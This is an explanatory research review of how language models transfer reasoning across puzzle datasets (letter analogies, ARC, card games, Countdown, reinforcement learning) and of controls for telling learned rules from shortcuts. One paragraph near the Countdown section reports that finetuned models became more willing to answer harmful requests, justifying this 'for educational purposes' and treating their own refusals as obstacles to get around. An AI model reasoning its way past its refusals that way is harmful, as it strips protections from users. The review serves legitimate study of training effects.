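One possible reason is that the models had no general representation of "next". According to Stevenson and colleagues, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) found a consistent internal representation of "opposite" in language models, but none of "next" or "previous". In the same paper, Llama-3.1 70B also became less accurate as more letters were moved from their usual places.

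### Whether the models only failed to count

Webb, Holyoak and Lu blamed the failures on the models' trouble counting letters' positions. They tested this in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, using a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code.

In one problem, qahv became qahm. Without being told to use code in this way, GPT-4 wrote a program that looked up the letters' positions, which were 12, 13, 14 and 15 before the change and 12, 13, 14 and 17 after it. GPT-4 concluded that the last letter moves two places and correctly changed kwbf to kwbt.

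Based on the errors that Webb, Holyoak and Lu list, GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 problems with steps of one letter and 30 of 60 with steps of two, which is roughly the human level. It did equally well with a second shuffled alphabet that they had made up, so it had not memorised the answers.

However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of counting, because the version without code had to answer with no explanation, while the version with code usually reasoned at length first. Either the code or the written reasoning could have raised the score. Ten problems in which GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by a step of two suggest that the code mattered. GPT-4 used code to measure the step in only one of them, the only one it solved. In the other nine, it wrongly assumed a step of one.

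Code did not help with every kind of problem. GPT-4 failed all 20 problems in which it had to replace a letter that was out of order. In 16 of them, it followed a different rule that also fitted the example. Sorting problems can be ambiguous in the same way. In the shuffled alphabet above, sorting the letters of xklyw gives xylkw, but so does swapping the second and fourth letters. For hrqaj, sorting gives jrqah and swapping gives haqrj. Only jrqah counts as correct, although haqrj also follows a rule that fits the example. Answers that followed an alternative rule like this made up 46% of GPT-4's errors, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

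Lewis and Mitchell reject the counting explanation. They point out that a solver doesn't need to know that b is the sixth letter, only which letter comes after it. When asked directly, GPT-4 always named the next letter or symbol correctly, and it named the previous one correctly at least 97% of the time. Stevenson and colleagues similarly found that Claude 3.5 named neighbouring letters and symbols about equally well in all three alphabets, even though its analogy score fell from 68% to 46%.

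Trouble counting letters is a weak explanation for failures on steps of one letter, because these models could find the next letter but often failed to use it in an analogy. It is more plausible for steps of two, because all four of Stevenson and colleagues' models were worse at naming the letter two places away. A low score in a new alphabet is therefore not enough to show that a model lacks the rule, and should be compared with the model's score on the separate steps.

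Scoring each letter separately also helps, because it shows partial success that scoring only the whole string would hide. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes a test in the ordinary alphabet in which the first letter changes to the one before it, as when bcd becomes acd. After two examples, a Gemma model got the first letter right only 23.6% of the time but always got the unchanged third letter right.

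### Models from 2026

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave each of five recent models 1,200 problems in a shuffled alphabet, using the same problem types as Webb, Holyoak and Lu.

| Model | Steps of one letter | Steps of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
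| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Four of the five models did better on steps of two than people in the earlier study, who averaged 51.5%. Language models no longer generally fail when the alphabet is shuffled.

Replacing a letter that is out of order remained difficult for some models. With steps of two, Kimi-K3 solved 48% of these problems, GLM-5.3 solved 7% and Qwen3.8-27B solved 3%. The models may have followed other valid rules, as GPT-4 did, but Long and colleagues did not classify the errors.

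The high scores are limited evidence of a general rule. Long and colleagues used a single shuffled alphabet from a benchmark that was already public, so it could have been in the models' training data. They also did not test the ordinary alphabet, so we don't know how much each model's accuracy fell when the order changed.

None of these studies finetuned a model on letter strings and then changed the alphabet. The closest experiment is in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025), which finetuned GPT-4o to count how often one letter occurs in a word. The model finetuned on "r" made errors in 0.74% of words when counting "r", 1.60% when counting "m" and 12.61% when counting "a". A model finetuned on "a" made errors in 0.44% of words when counting "a". Finetuning on "r" seems to have helped with "m", but it left the model about as inaccurate on "a" as the untuned GPT-4o.

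A researcher could finetune one copy of a model on letter-string problems in the ordinary alphabet and another on problems in several shuffled alphabets, then test both copies and the untuned model in a new alphabet. Those three scores are enough to calculate the transferred share.

### Asking a model for its rule

Changing the alphabet can show that a model depended on the familiar one, but it can't show which rule the model followed. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to state their rules. They use "performance" for a test score and "competence" for the general ability the test is supposed to measure, and a solver can have one without the other.

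Beger and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC's 480 test grids. The models received the puzzles either as text, with a digit for each colour, or as images. They had one attempt to give both the output grid and a rule in words. Beger and colleagues compared the models' answers with people's unpublished answers from an earlier study by Moskvichev and colleagues, in which people worked from images.

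The researchers then sorted the rules by hand as intended, unintended or wrong. An intended rule uses the idea that the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the demonstrations but relies on some other pattern, and a wrong rule does not fit them. Four members of the team independently sorted the same 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed on an average of about 85% of the rules.

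In one puzzle, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects from the grid. Claude's stated rule matched this. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digit that represents each shape's colour, and remove the first two. This rule worked for the demonstrations, but the digits are arbitrary labels, and Gemini's output for the test grid was wrong.

The table shows how many grids each solver got right and what kinds of rules the solvers stated for those grids. The models could use Python and ran at medium reasoning effort.

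| Solver and input | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 3.0% |
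| People, images | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

When the tasks were given as text, o3 scored slightly higher than people, but about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 7% of people's. Beger and colleagues conclude that judging a model by accuracy alone can overestimate its competence.

The size of this gap is uncertain because many of the human rules were missing or unclear. People's figure would be 9% if these unclassified rules were like the others, and 26%, almost the same as o3's, if all of them were unintended or wrong. The first assumption seems more plausible, since people can understand a puzzle and still describe it badly.

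People also had no digits to mislead them. Beger and colleagues accept that people working from text might use some of the same shortcuts, though nobody has tested this. They argue that, judging by the stated rules, others have been partly mistaken in treating high scores on the text version as evidence of humanlike abstraction.

Unintended rules are also less reliable than intended ones. Converting the percentages for o3 with text into counts gives about 275 intended rules, of which 264 (96%) came with a correct grid, compared with 76 of 137 unintended rules (55%) and 23 of 65 wrong rules (35%). The unintended rules fitted every demonstration, but almost half came with a wrong answer for the new grid.

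### Right rules with wrong grids

With images, the models found the rule more often than their scores suggested. Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5% of the test grids but produced the correct output for only 5.8%. For o3, the figures were 40.0% and 29.2%, and for Claude, 14.4% and 6.9%.

The models often misread the grids, getting the number of rows or columns wrong, putting objects slightly out of place or confusing colours. Beger and colleagues found such errors in 49% of o3's answers, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. With Python, o3's score on images rose from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because it could use image-processing software to read the grid. The much smaller Vision ARC, which receives the exact colour of every cell, solved 57.1% of ConceptARC's test grids in two attempts.

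A model can also score low because of how it formats its answers. When Claude worked from text without Python, its score rose from 60.2% to 72.5% once Beger and colleagues accepted grids with extra brackets or other separators. Transfer could similarly look worse than it is if a finetuned model infers the right rule on a second dataset but misreads the grids or formats its answer incorrectly.

### Whether the stated rule is the one used

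A model could solve a puzzle one way and state a rule that describes another, so Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule matched the grid given with it, even when both were wrong. The two matched in 98.1% of o3's answers, 94.5% of Gemini's and 92.4% of Claude's when the puzzles were presented as text, and in more than 93% of each model's answers when they were presented as images.

This makes it unlikely that the rules were unrelated to the answers, but different rules can produce the same grid. In one puzzle, the solver must find the bottom shape in a pile of overlapping shapes. Claude's stated rule was to choose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule gives the right answer for all three test grids, so comparing it with the grids cannot show whether Claude used it. A stronger check would use a new pile in which the bottom shape fills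 most of its rectangle. If Claude then chose a shape higher up, it would probably be using its stated rule.

The stated rules also varied from one attempt to the next. Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 test grids, and only about 55% of the rules fell into the same category all three times. The overall share of rules in each category stayed stable, so these shares are a better guide to a model's general tendencies than to its method for a particular puzzle.

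### Replacing ARC's digits with symbols

Many of the unintended rules depended on the digits, so Beger and colleagues also replaced each digit in ARC with a symbol, such as ! for 0 and ? for 1. They kept the rules and grids the same and ran GPT-5.2 twice on the public evaluation tasks.

| Test set | Digits, two runs | Symbols, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% |

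They think that GPT-5.2 had overfitted to the digits by training on ARC tasks. This is plausible, given that Gemini 3 Deep Think recognised ARC's colour code without being told about it. But symbols could also be harder to process for reasons unrelated to ARC. A model may split a row of symbols into tokens less regularly than a row of digits, or its training data may have included more tables of numbers than of symbols.

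One could separate these explanations by swapping the digits among themselves, so that 3 stands for magenta and 6 for green. The grids would still consist of digits, but the digits would no longer stand for ARC's usual colours. If accuracy fell as much as it did with symbols, training on ARC would be the likely cause. Even then, that training would explain only part of the ARC-AGI-1 score, since GPT-5.2 kept more than four fifths of its accuracy when symbols replaced the digits.

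## Reinforcement learning on puzzles and transfer to other tasks

Most of the models described so far learned from puzzles paired with correct answers. Developers also train language models on puzzles with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and a program checks them. Some of these models improved on competition mathematics as well as on other puzzles, which is much wider transfer than from one Raven layout to another.

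### Rewarding a model's own attempts

Ordinary finetuning gives the model a puzzle and a reference answer and adjusts the weights to make each token of that answer more likely. The reference may be only the final result or a worked solution that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model makes several attempts at each puzzle without a solution to copy, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

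GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the method in most of the experiments below, compares attempts at the same puzzle. If attempt i earns the reward rᵢ, its weight in training is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model attempts a puzzle eight times and gets two right, where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Subtracting the average score (0.25) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.43) gives each right attempt a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that puzzle. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally.

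### Reasoning Gym

In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) published more than 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, each on one category of puzzle, and tested each copy on other categories. A dash means they reported no score.

| Test category | Untuned | Trained on algebra | Trained on algorithms | Trained on logic | Trained on games |
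|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8% | – | 52.9% | – | 45.6% |
| Arithmetic | 29.6% | 46.1% | 45.2% | – | – |
| Geometry | 0.8% | – | 23.2% | – | 6.8% |
| Algorithms | 13.5% | 20.7% | – | 16.4% | – |
| Cognition | 11.6% | – | – | 24.9% | 24.7% |
| Graphs | 19.8% | – | – | 28.9% | 22.5% |
| Games | 8.4% | 9.2% | – | 7.6% | – |
| ARC | 6.5% | 4.2% | – | – | 4.3% |

Thirteen of the 16 cross-category scores rose, some by a large amount, but the ARC scores, which matter most for abstract reasoning, fell in both tests.

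Stojanovski's team also trained on several tasks from one category and tested on a different task from the same category. The gains were smaller than those across categories, at 11.7 points for algebra and 2.0 for cognition, even though related tasks presumably share more rules. The comparison is rough because the test sets differ and, with 50 test problems per task, a gain of 2.0 points is only one problem. Still, it suggests that much of the cross-category gain came from something more general than the rules of particular puzzles.

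The team then trained the models on a mixture of algebra, arithmetic and geometry puzzles and tested them on two established benchmarks. Qwen's score rose from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH, a set of competition-style problems. Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model of similar size, went from 45.1% to 46.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both models gained only half a percentage point on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

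The gap between the two models is a reason to be cautious about the MATH result. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which mathematics scores rose even when the rewards were random or known to be wrong. The effect was strong in Qwen models and much weaker in others. Qwen's extra nine points may therefore reflect mathematics it already knew, which almost any reinforcement learning would have brought out.

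### Enigmata

In *Enigmata*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) did something similar with 36 kinds of puzzle, including sudoku and minesweeper, and a much larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. The trained model scored 32.8% on ARC and 0.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Neither score measures transfer from the other puzzles, because the training included ARC tasks. According to ByteDance Seed's *Enigmata* project page, both main stages of training also included mathematics problems, so the model's mathematics results don't measure transfer from the puzzles either.

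A second experiment is more informative. ByteDance added the puzzles to the training of Seed1.5-Thinking, a reasoning model with 200 billion parameters, and its scores rose on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model was already strong at mathematics, which suggests that the puzzles added something that its other training had not. Showing that puzzles in particular were responsible would require comparing this model with a copy given the same amount of extra training on something else.

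Some of the puzzles also had faults. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a corrected version of the puzzle set that leaves out the crosswords, which a program had assembled from a pool of clues and filled out with made-up letters. In two other families, the checking program accepted only one stored solution even when others were valid. A model trained with such a checker gets more reward by guessing which solution the generator tends to produce, a regularity of the dataset that would not help on other tasks.

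### Skills that need their own training data

Cheng and colleagues studied more systematically which skills improve with training on other skills. Their collection, Guru, has 92,000 problems in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, tables and simulation (working out what a program will output). They took 3,000 problems from each domain and trained separate copies of the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on each set.

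Models improved at mathematics, code and science after training on other domains, but they improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless they trained on problems of the same kind. Scores on the ARC tasks in Guru's logic domain barely rose after training on other domains. Training on all six domains together produced scores on each test about as high as training on that test's domain alone, and sometimes higher.

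Cheng and colleagues think pretraining explains the difference. Qwen2.5's pretraining data included a lot of mathematics, code and science, so reinforcement learning of any kind could bring out skills the model already had in those areas. The data included few logic puzzles, so the model had to learn to solve them. They tested this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. On AIME, the untuned seven-billion-parameter model matched the trained one at 64 attempts, so training had mostly increased how often the model produced solutions it could already reach. On zebra puzzles, where the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, the trained models stayed ahead.

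Difficulty may also be part of the explanation. Within mathematics, the easier tests gained more from training on other domains than AIME did, and ARC was among the hardest tests. Compared with training on unfiltered problems, training only on harder mathematics problems raised the AIME score from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered the score on HumanEval, a fairly easy programming test, from 82.3% to 73.1%.

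Training directly on zebra puzzles can appear to help a great deal. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on all of Guru scored 39.4% on them, while three models trained from the same base, mainly on mathematics or science, scored between 0.07% and 1.0%. However, the test gives partial credit, so filling in the houses at random should score well above 1%. The three other models probably failed to produce a readable answer in most cases, so part of the 38-point gap may come from learning how to write the answer down.

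On ARC, the Guru model, which had ARC tasks in its training set, scored 3.3%, while the others scored at most 0.75%. The benefit of direct training was small.

### The card game with a changed rule

Reinforcement learning is often said to transfer where ordinary supervised finetuning (SFT) does not. The best-known evidence comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). In its card game, the model must combine four cards into an expression that equals 24, using each card once. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the instructions stated the new values.

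Before further training, a version of Llama-3.2 scored 11.5% under the new rule. Further finetuning lowered the score to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 15.0%. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Finetuning lowered its accuracy per step from 80.8% to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%.

The two methods overlapped somewhat, because reinforcement learning started from a model that had already had some finetuning. Without that finetuning, the model gave rambling answers and never received a reward. The gain in the card game also depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from the checking program. Reinforcement learning added about half a point under the new rule with one round of checking, and six points with ten rounds.

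Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, suspected that finetuned models failed because they had learned to ignore instructions that never changed during training. They tested this by telling a model the new card values but scoring its answers by the old ones. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. "Varied rules" means the card values changed from one training example to the next.

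| Training | Old rule | Face cards count 5 | Face cards count 11, 12, 13 | Five cards | New rule stated, old rule marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 68% |
| Answers only, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Worked solutions | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% | 0% |
| Worked solutions, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% | 0% |

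The 68% in the last column is strong evidence that the answer-only model learned a shortcut. It solved almost as many hands as before, but it used the rule that the instructions had just replaced. Varying the rules stopped this, though the model still failed when a face card took a value above 10. Worked solutions mostly fixed that too. With both changes, finetuning beat reinforcement learning on everything except hands of five cards.

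This does not make reinforcement learning unnecessary, because the finetuned model that Lin and colleagues compared with reinforcement learning was trained on worked solutions from another model, which had itself been trained on the same game by reinforcement learning. They also chose the checkpoint for each model by its average score on these tests.

Later replies point to differences in the amount and kind of training data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 sets of problems from other fields. Reinforcement learning uses eight attempts per problem, whereas finetuning usually uses one solution. Finetuning on one solution per problem did worse than reinforcement learning on the other fields, but it did as well when given the same total number of attempts, about 138,000. About 98,000 of these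 attempts had wrong final answers, and including them still helped, perhaps because many of their steps were correct. The best mixture took 90% of its solutions from a model already trained by reinforcement learning, so the reservation about Lin's result applies here too.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, also improved transfer by changing one line of the finetuning procedure while keeping the data the same. A 2026 survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, concludes that poor transfer after finetuning may reflect unfavourable training conditions rather than an inherent limit. That seems right for the card game. Chu's result holds for finetuning with one fixed rule, which is how developers have often trained puzzle-solving models.

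### Memorising puzzles and improving on new ones

The earlier paper *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that a model can memorise and learn at once, although the slogan that finetuning memorises suggests it does only one or the other. The study used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that they are both knights. If Ben were telling the truth, Ann would be a knight and her statement would be true, which would make Ben a knave, and knaves never tell the truth. So Ben is a knave, and Ann, who said so, is a knight.

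Xie's team measured memorisation by changing one statement in a puzzle so that the answer changed too, or by rewording the puzzle. Their score is

memorisation = (puzzles solved − puzzles still solved after the change) / all puzzles

A model scores 0.5 if it solves 100 out of 100 training puzzles but only 50 of them after the change. Finetuned models scored about 0.5 on training puzzles with eight people. Their accuracy fell almost to zero when the puzzle said that knights lie and knaves tell the truth. Lin's model made a similar mistake when it kept using the old card values.

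Yet the same models improved on puzzles they had not seen, including ones with more or fewer people than in training. GPT-4o-mini, finetuned on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no explanations, went from near zero to 52% on new eight-person puzzles and reached about 90% on those with four or five people. It could not have solved these new puzzles by recalling answers. As training went on, the models memorised more puzzles in total, but when puzzles they had solved were changed, they failed a smaller share of them.

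A high memorisation score is therefore weak evidence that a model has only memorised. But these puzzles all belong to one family with one underlying rule, and the models had learned that rule narrowly, since they failed almost completely when the roles were reversed.

Xie and colleagues also finetuned models on only wrong answers, each with at least one person's role reversed. Llama3-8B still improved. Xie and colleagues suggest that it learned from the roles that were still correct, but if the number of reversed roles is equally likely to be anything from one to all, more than half of the roles are wrong on average. Llama3-8B may instead have learned how to format an answer. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, did not improve when finetuned on only wrong answers to five-person puzzles, so its gains from correct answers must have come from more than learning the format.

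### From a number game to competition mathematics

The clearest case of puzzle training that helps with quite different problems comes from finetuning, not reinforcement learning. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. They finetuned several models on about 20,000 Countdown puzzles with long worked solutions, in which a larger model tries a combination, checks it and goes back if it fails. They finetuned other copies of the models on about as many mathematics problems, with solutions from the same larger model. The models' scores are enough to calculate what share of the gain transferred.

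| Model and test | Untuned | After Countdown | After mathematics | Transferred share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, MATH500 | 77.8% | 91.5% | 95.1% | 79% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 14.7% | 41.7% | 66.0% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 76.8% | 87.6% | 90.1% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 26.0% | 47.7% | 39% |
| InternLM2.5-20B, MATH500 | 53.7% | 54.5% | 80.3% | 3% |
| InternLM2.5-20B, AIME 2024 | 1.7% | 2.3% | 16.7% | 4% |

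Training the Qwen3 models on a number game gave between two fifths and four fifths of the benefit of training on mathematics itself. Qwen3-14B also rose from 44.1% to 53.0% on GPQA's science questions, though it became slightly worse at following instructions. InternLM gained almost nothing on mathematics from the same puzzles. Ren's team thinks the model lacked the mathematical knowledge to make use of the new way of working.

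The length of training also mattered. After Qwen3-14B trained on mathematics for one pass through the data, its scores in several other areas fell or barely changed. After eight passes, most of those scores exceeded the untuned model's, so an experimenter who stopped early would have concluded that finetuning does not transfer.

### Better formatting and longer answers

A model can score higher on a second test merely by learning to format its answers so that the scoring program can read them, as LLaMA2 may have done with Raven puzzles. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* mentions an experiment in which just ten worked examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning scores.

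Hou's results show how much this can distort a comparison. On MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives about 10%, the untuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2%. One finetuned copy scored only 1.1%, so it must usually have failed to give a readable answer. The copy trained by reinforcement learning scored 45.7%. If the 12 tests count equally, MMLU-Pro accounts for three of the ten points that reinforcement learning added to the average, and some of those three probably come from formatting.

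Stojanovski and colleagues left the bonus for good formatting out of their test scores, but a correct answer in the wrong format still counted as wrong, so the rise in geometry from 0.8% to 23.2% could include a good deal of format learning. Cheng's team took more care. They trained each model until its scores levelled off, used the same general instructions throughout, and found similar patterns in a larger model that was better at following instructions. This makes it less likely that their models were simply still learning to follow instructions, but a model trained on mathematics may still be unable to write out the solution to a zebra puzzle in the required form.

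Ren and colleagues have the best control for formatting. They trained another copy of Qwen3-14B on the mathematics problems with only short solutions and answers, removing the exploratory reasoning. This copy had just as much practice at presenting mathematical answers, but its AIME score rose only from 14.7% to 17.0%, while the copy trained on Countdown reached 41.7%. On MATH500, it gained 4.6 points, compared with 13.7 for the Countdown copy. Formatting can therefore explain little of Countdown's gain on AIME and perhaps a third of its gain on MATH500.

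Length is harder to rule out as an explanation, since the exploratory solutions are much longer. But longer answers were not enough by themselves to raise scores. When Ren's team trained models of four sizes on the long mathematics solutions, the smallest kept producing very long answers and gained little or got worse. The larger models' answers were longest when their scores were lowest, and became shorter as the scores recovered. Cheng's team found that during training on logic alone, answers to logic puzzles became shorter while rewards rose. These results don't show how the Countdown-trained model would do on AIME if its answers had to be as short as the untuned model's.

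The models probably carried over from Countdown a habit of trying something, checking it, and trying something else if it fails, because the game contains no rule that would solve an AIME problem. A side effect of training on the long mathematics solutions fits this explanation. The models became more willing to answer harmful requests, often after generating justifications such as "for educational purposes". Such reasoning appeared in 67.3% of responses, against 31.0% after training on the short solutions and 6.3% before training. Ren's team suggests that the models had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles and treated their own refusal as another obstacle.

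## How to tell a learned rule from a dataset regularity

Ren and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on short solutions, so they could estimate how much of Countdown's benefit came from formatting. Researchers working with Raven's matrices, ARC and letter strings used many other comparisons, each of which rules out only some of the possible explanations for a score.

### Why a model may do badly on a second dataset

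Suppose a model finetuned on dataset A scores 98% on A and 30% on dataset B. There are at least five possible reasons, and an experimenter can check each of them:

- The model learned a shortcut that works on A but not on B. It should then also fail on puzzles that look just like A's but in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Lin and colleagues caught their card-game model this way, when it kept using the old card values.
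- The model learned the rule but cannot read B's puzzles. It should then also fail at simple questions about the input, such as how many rows a grid has. Gemini 2.5 Pro stated the intended rule for about four times as many image puzzles as it solved.
- The model learned the rule only for some attributes. Its score should then be high on the puzzles in B where those attributes follow the rule and low on the others.
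- B is harder or needs other rules. If it is harder, a copy trained on B itself should also score below 98%. If it needs other rules, that copy may do well, and the experimenter has to compare the rules of the two datasets directly.
- The answer format broke. Many answers should then be unreadable, and a more tolerant scoring program should raise the score, as it did for Claude on ConceptARC.

Several of these can be true at once. Checking the format and how the model reads the input requires no training, so it makes sense to start with those checks.

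### How a shared shortcut produces good transfer

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were smaller and always at the top left or bottom right. A network could therefore use shape, size or position, and the training pictures did not favour any one of them. This network learned position, so its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched the category.

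If another artist drew the stars and moons for a second dataset but put them in the same corners, the network would score almost perfectly on it, and it would look as if shape recognition had transferred.

*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in real datasets. It studied models trained on a dataset called SQuAD to answer questions by picking a phrase from a passage. Researchers often use other question-answering datasets to check whether such models generalise. The paper measured how much each model relied on five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question, by comparing the model's accuracy on questions that the shortcut solves with its accuracy on the rest.

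They then ranked the models by reliance on shortcuts and by score on each dataset. The correlation between the shortcut ranking and the NaturalQuestions ranking was only 0.09, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.70 for SQuAD's own validation set, which should be the weaker test. Someone who used scores on NaturalQuestions or NewsQA to pick the most robust model could end up with one that relied 23% more on shortcuts.

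One reason is that the datasets share shortcuts. Models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on these shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because TriviaQA also exposed reliance on shortcuts better than the other datasets did.

RAVEN's layouts share a shortcut too, since the same program generated all their wrong answers. To test whether such a shortcut carries over from dataset A to dataset B, one can train a model on A's answer options alone, without the puzzles, and test it on B's. If it beats guessing, some of the full model's transfer may come from the options. ARC puzzles have no answer options, but one could run simple programs, like the 12 shortcut solvers of Nguyen and Trinh, on both datasets.

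Geirhos and colleagues recommend assuming that a high score comes from a shortcut if a shortcut could adequately explain it. They adapt this principle from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's 1903 advice on interpreting animal behaviour. They also mention rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by colour but were smelling the paint.

### Nine tests compared

| Test | What the experimenter changes | Result if the model learned the rule | Result if it did not | What stays undecided |
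|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only baseline | Hides the puzzle and shows only the options | Accuracy near guessing | Accuracy well above guessing, if the options give away the answer | Whether a model that sees the puzzle still uses the options |
| Shuffled labels | Reassigns A's training answers at random | Most of the gain on B disappears | Gains from format or vocabulary remain | Whether a lost gain came from the rule or from a shortcut tied to the answers |
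| Held-out combinations | Tests pairings of rule and attribute missing from training | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy falls towards guessing | Whether the model lacks the rule or learned to ignore the attribute |
| Changed surface | Keeps the rule but uses new letters, symbols or colours | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls | Whether the model merely has trouble reading the new surface |
| Changed rule, same surface | Keeps the look of the puzzles but uses a new rule | Answers follow the new rule | Answers follow the old rule | Whether other wrong answers come from a harder rule |
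| Relearning speed | Trains the model briefly on B | It learns B faster than a copy trained on shuffled labels | It learns B no faster than that copy | Whether the random answers slowed the copy down |
| Tuning one part | Trains only the input layer or the task embedding | High accuracy | Low accuracy | Whether tuning built a new procedure or missed an existing one |
| Probe | Trains a classifier to read the rule from internal vectors | High accuracy on new puzzles | Accuracy near guessing | Whether the network uses the information |
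| Stated rule | Asks for the rule along with the answer | The intended rule | Another rule | Whether the model followed the rule it stated |

The answer-only baseline, held-out combinations and changed surface tests are the easiest to interpret because they either evaluate a finished model or need only one extra training run. The other tests depend on a comparison that can be flawed.

### Training on uninformative answers

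Any gain that remains when the model is trained on shuffled labels cannot come from learning the rule. If the gain disappears, that is weaker evidence that the model had learned the rule, because training on random answers can also hurt performance.

In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained an image-recognition network on 20,000 photographs with random labels, then on 25,000 others with real labels. In one setting, training on random labels first sped up the second training, even after the researchers scaled the weights back to their original size. With a different starting weight scale and number of labels, training on random labels first slowed the second training. They trace the benefit to the first layer, whose weights come to match the main ways the images vary, and the harm to later layers, which become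 too specialised.

If a copy of the model trained on shuffled labels does badly on B, practice with the surface features may not have helped, or it may have helped while the shuffled labels cancelled out the benefit. Relearning speed has the same problem, because a model trained on the real answers could learn B faster than the shuffled copy only because the shuffled labels had held that copy back.

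The shuffled-label control also removes more information in some tasks than in others. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) tests audio models with worked examples in the prompt. Shuffling the examples' labels kept the answer format intact. It made speech transcription worse, but in tasks with only two or four possible answers, the examples seem to have mainly shown the model what those answers were. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (2025) rejects this control for fitting numerical functions, especially if the model was pretrained on similar problems.

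ARC is closer to transcription because the answer is a whole grid. Shuffling outputs between puzzles would remove both the rule and simpler patterns, such as the output being mostly a copy of the input, so a large drop in performance would show only that some link between input and output mattered.

In reinforcement learning, the equivalent control rewards answers at random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, against 29.1 for correct rewards, so almost three quarters of the gain did not depend on the rewards being correct. One proposed explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while a Llama model could do so for only 3.8%. The gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

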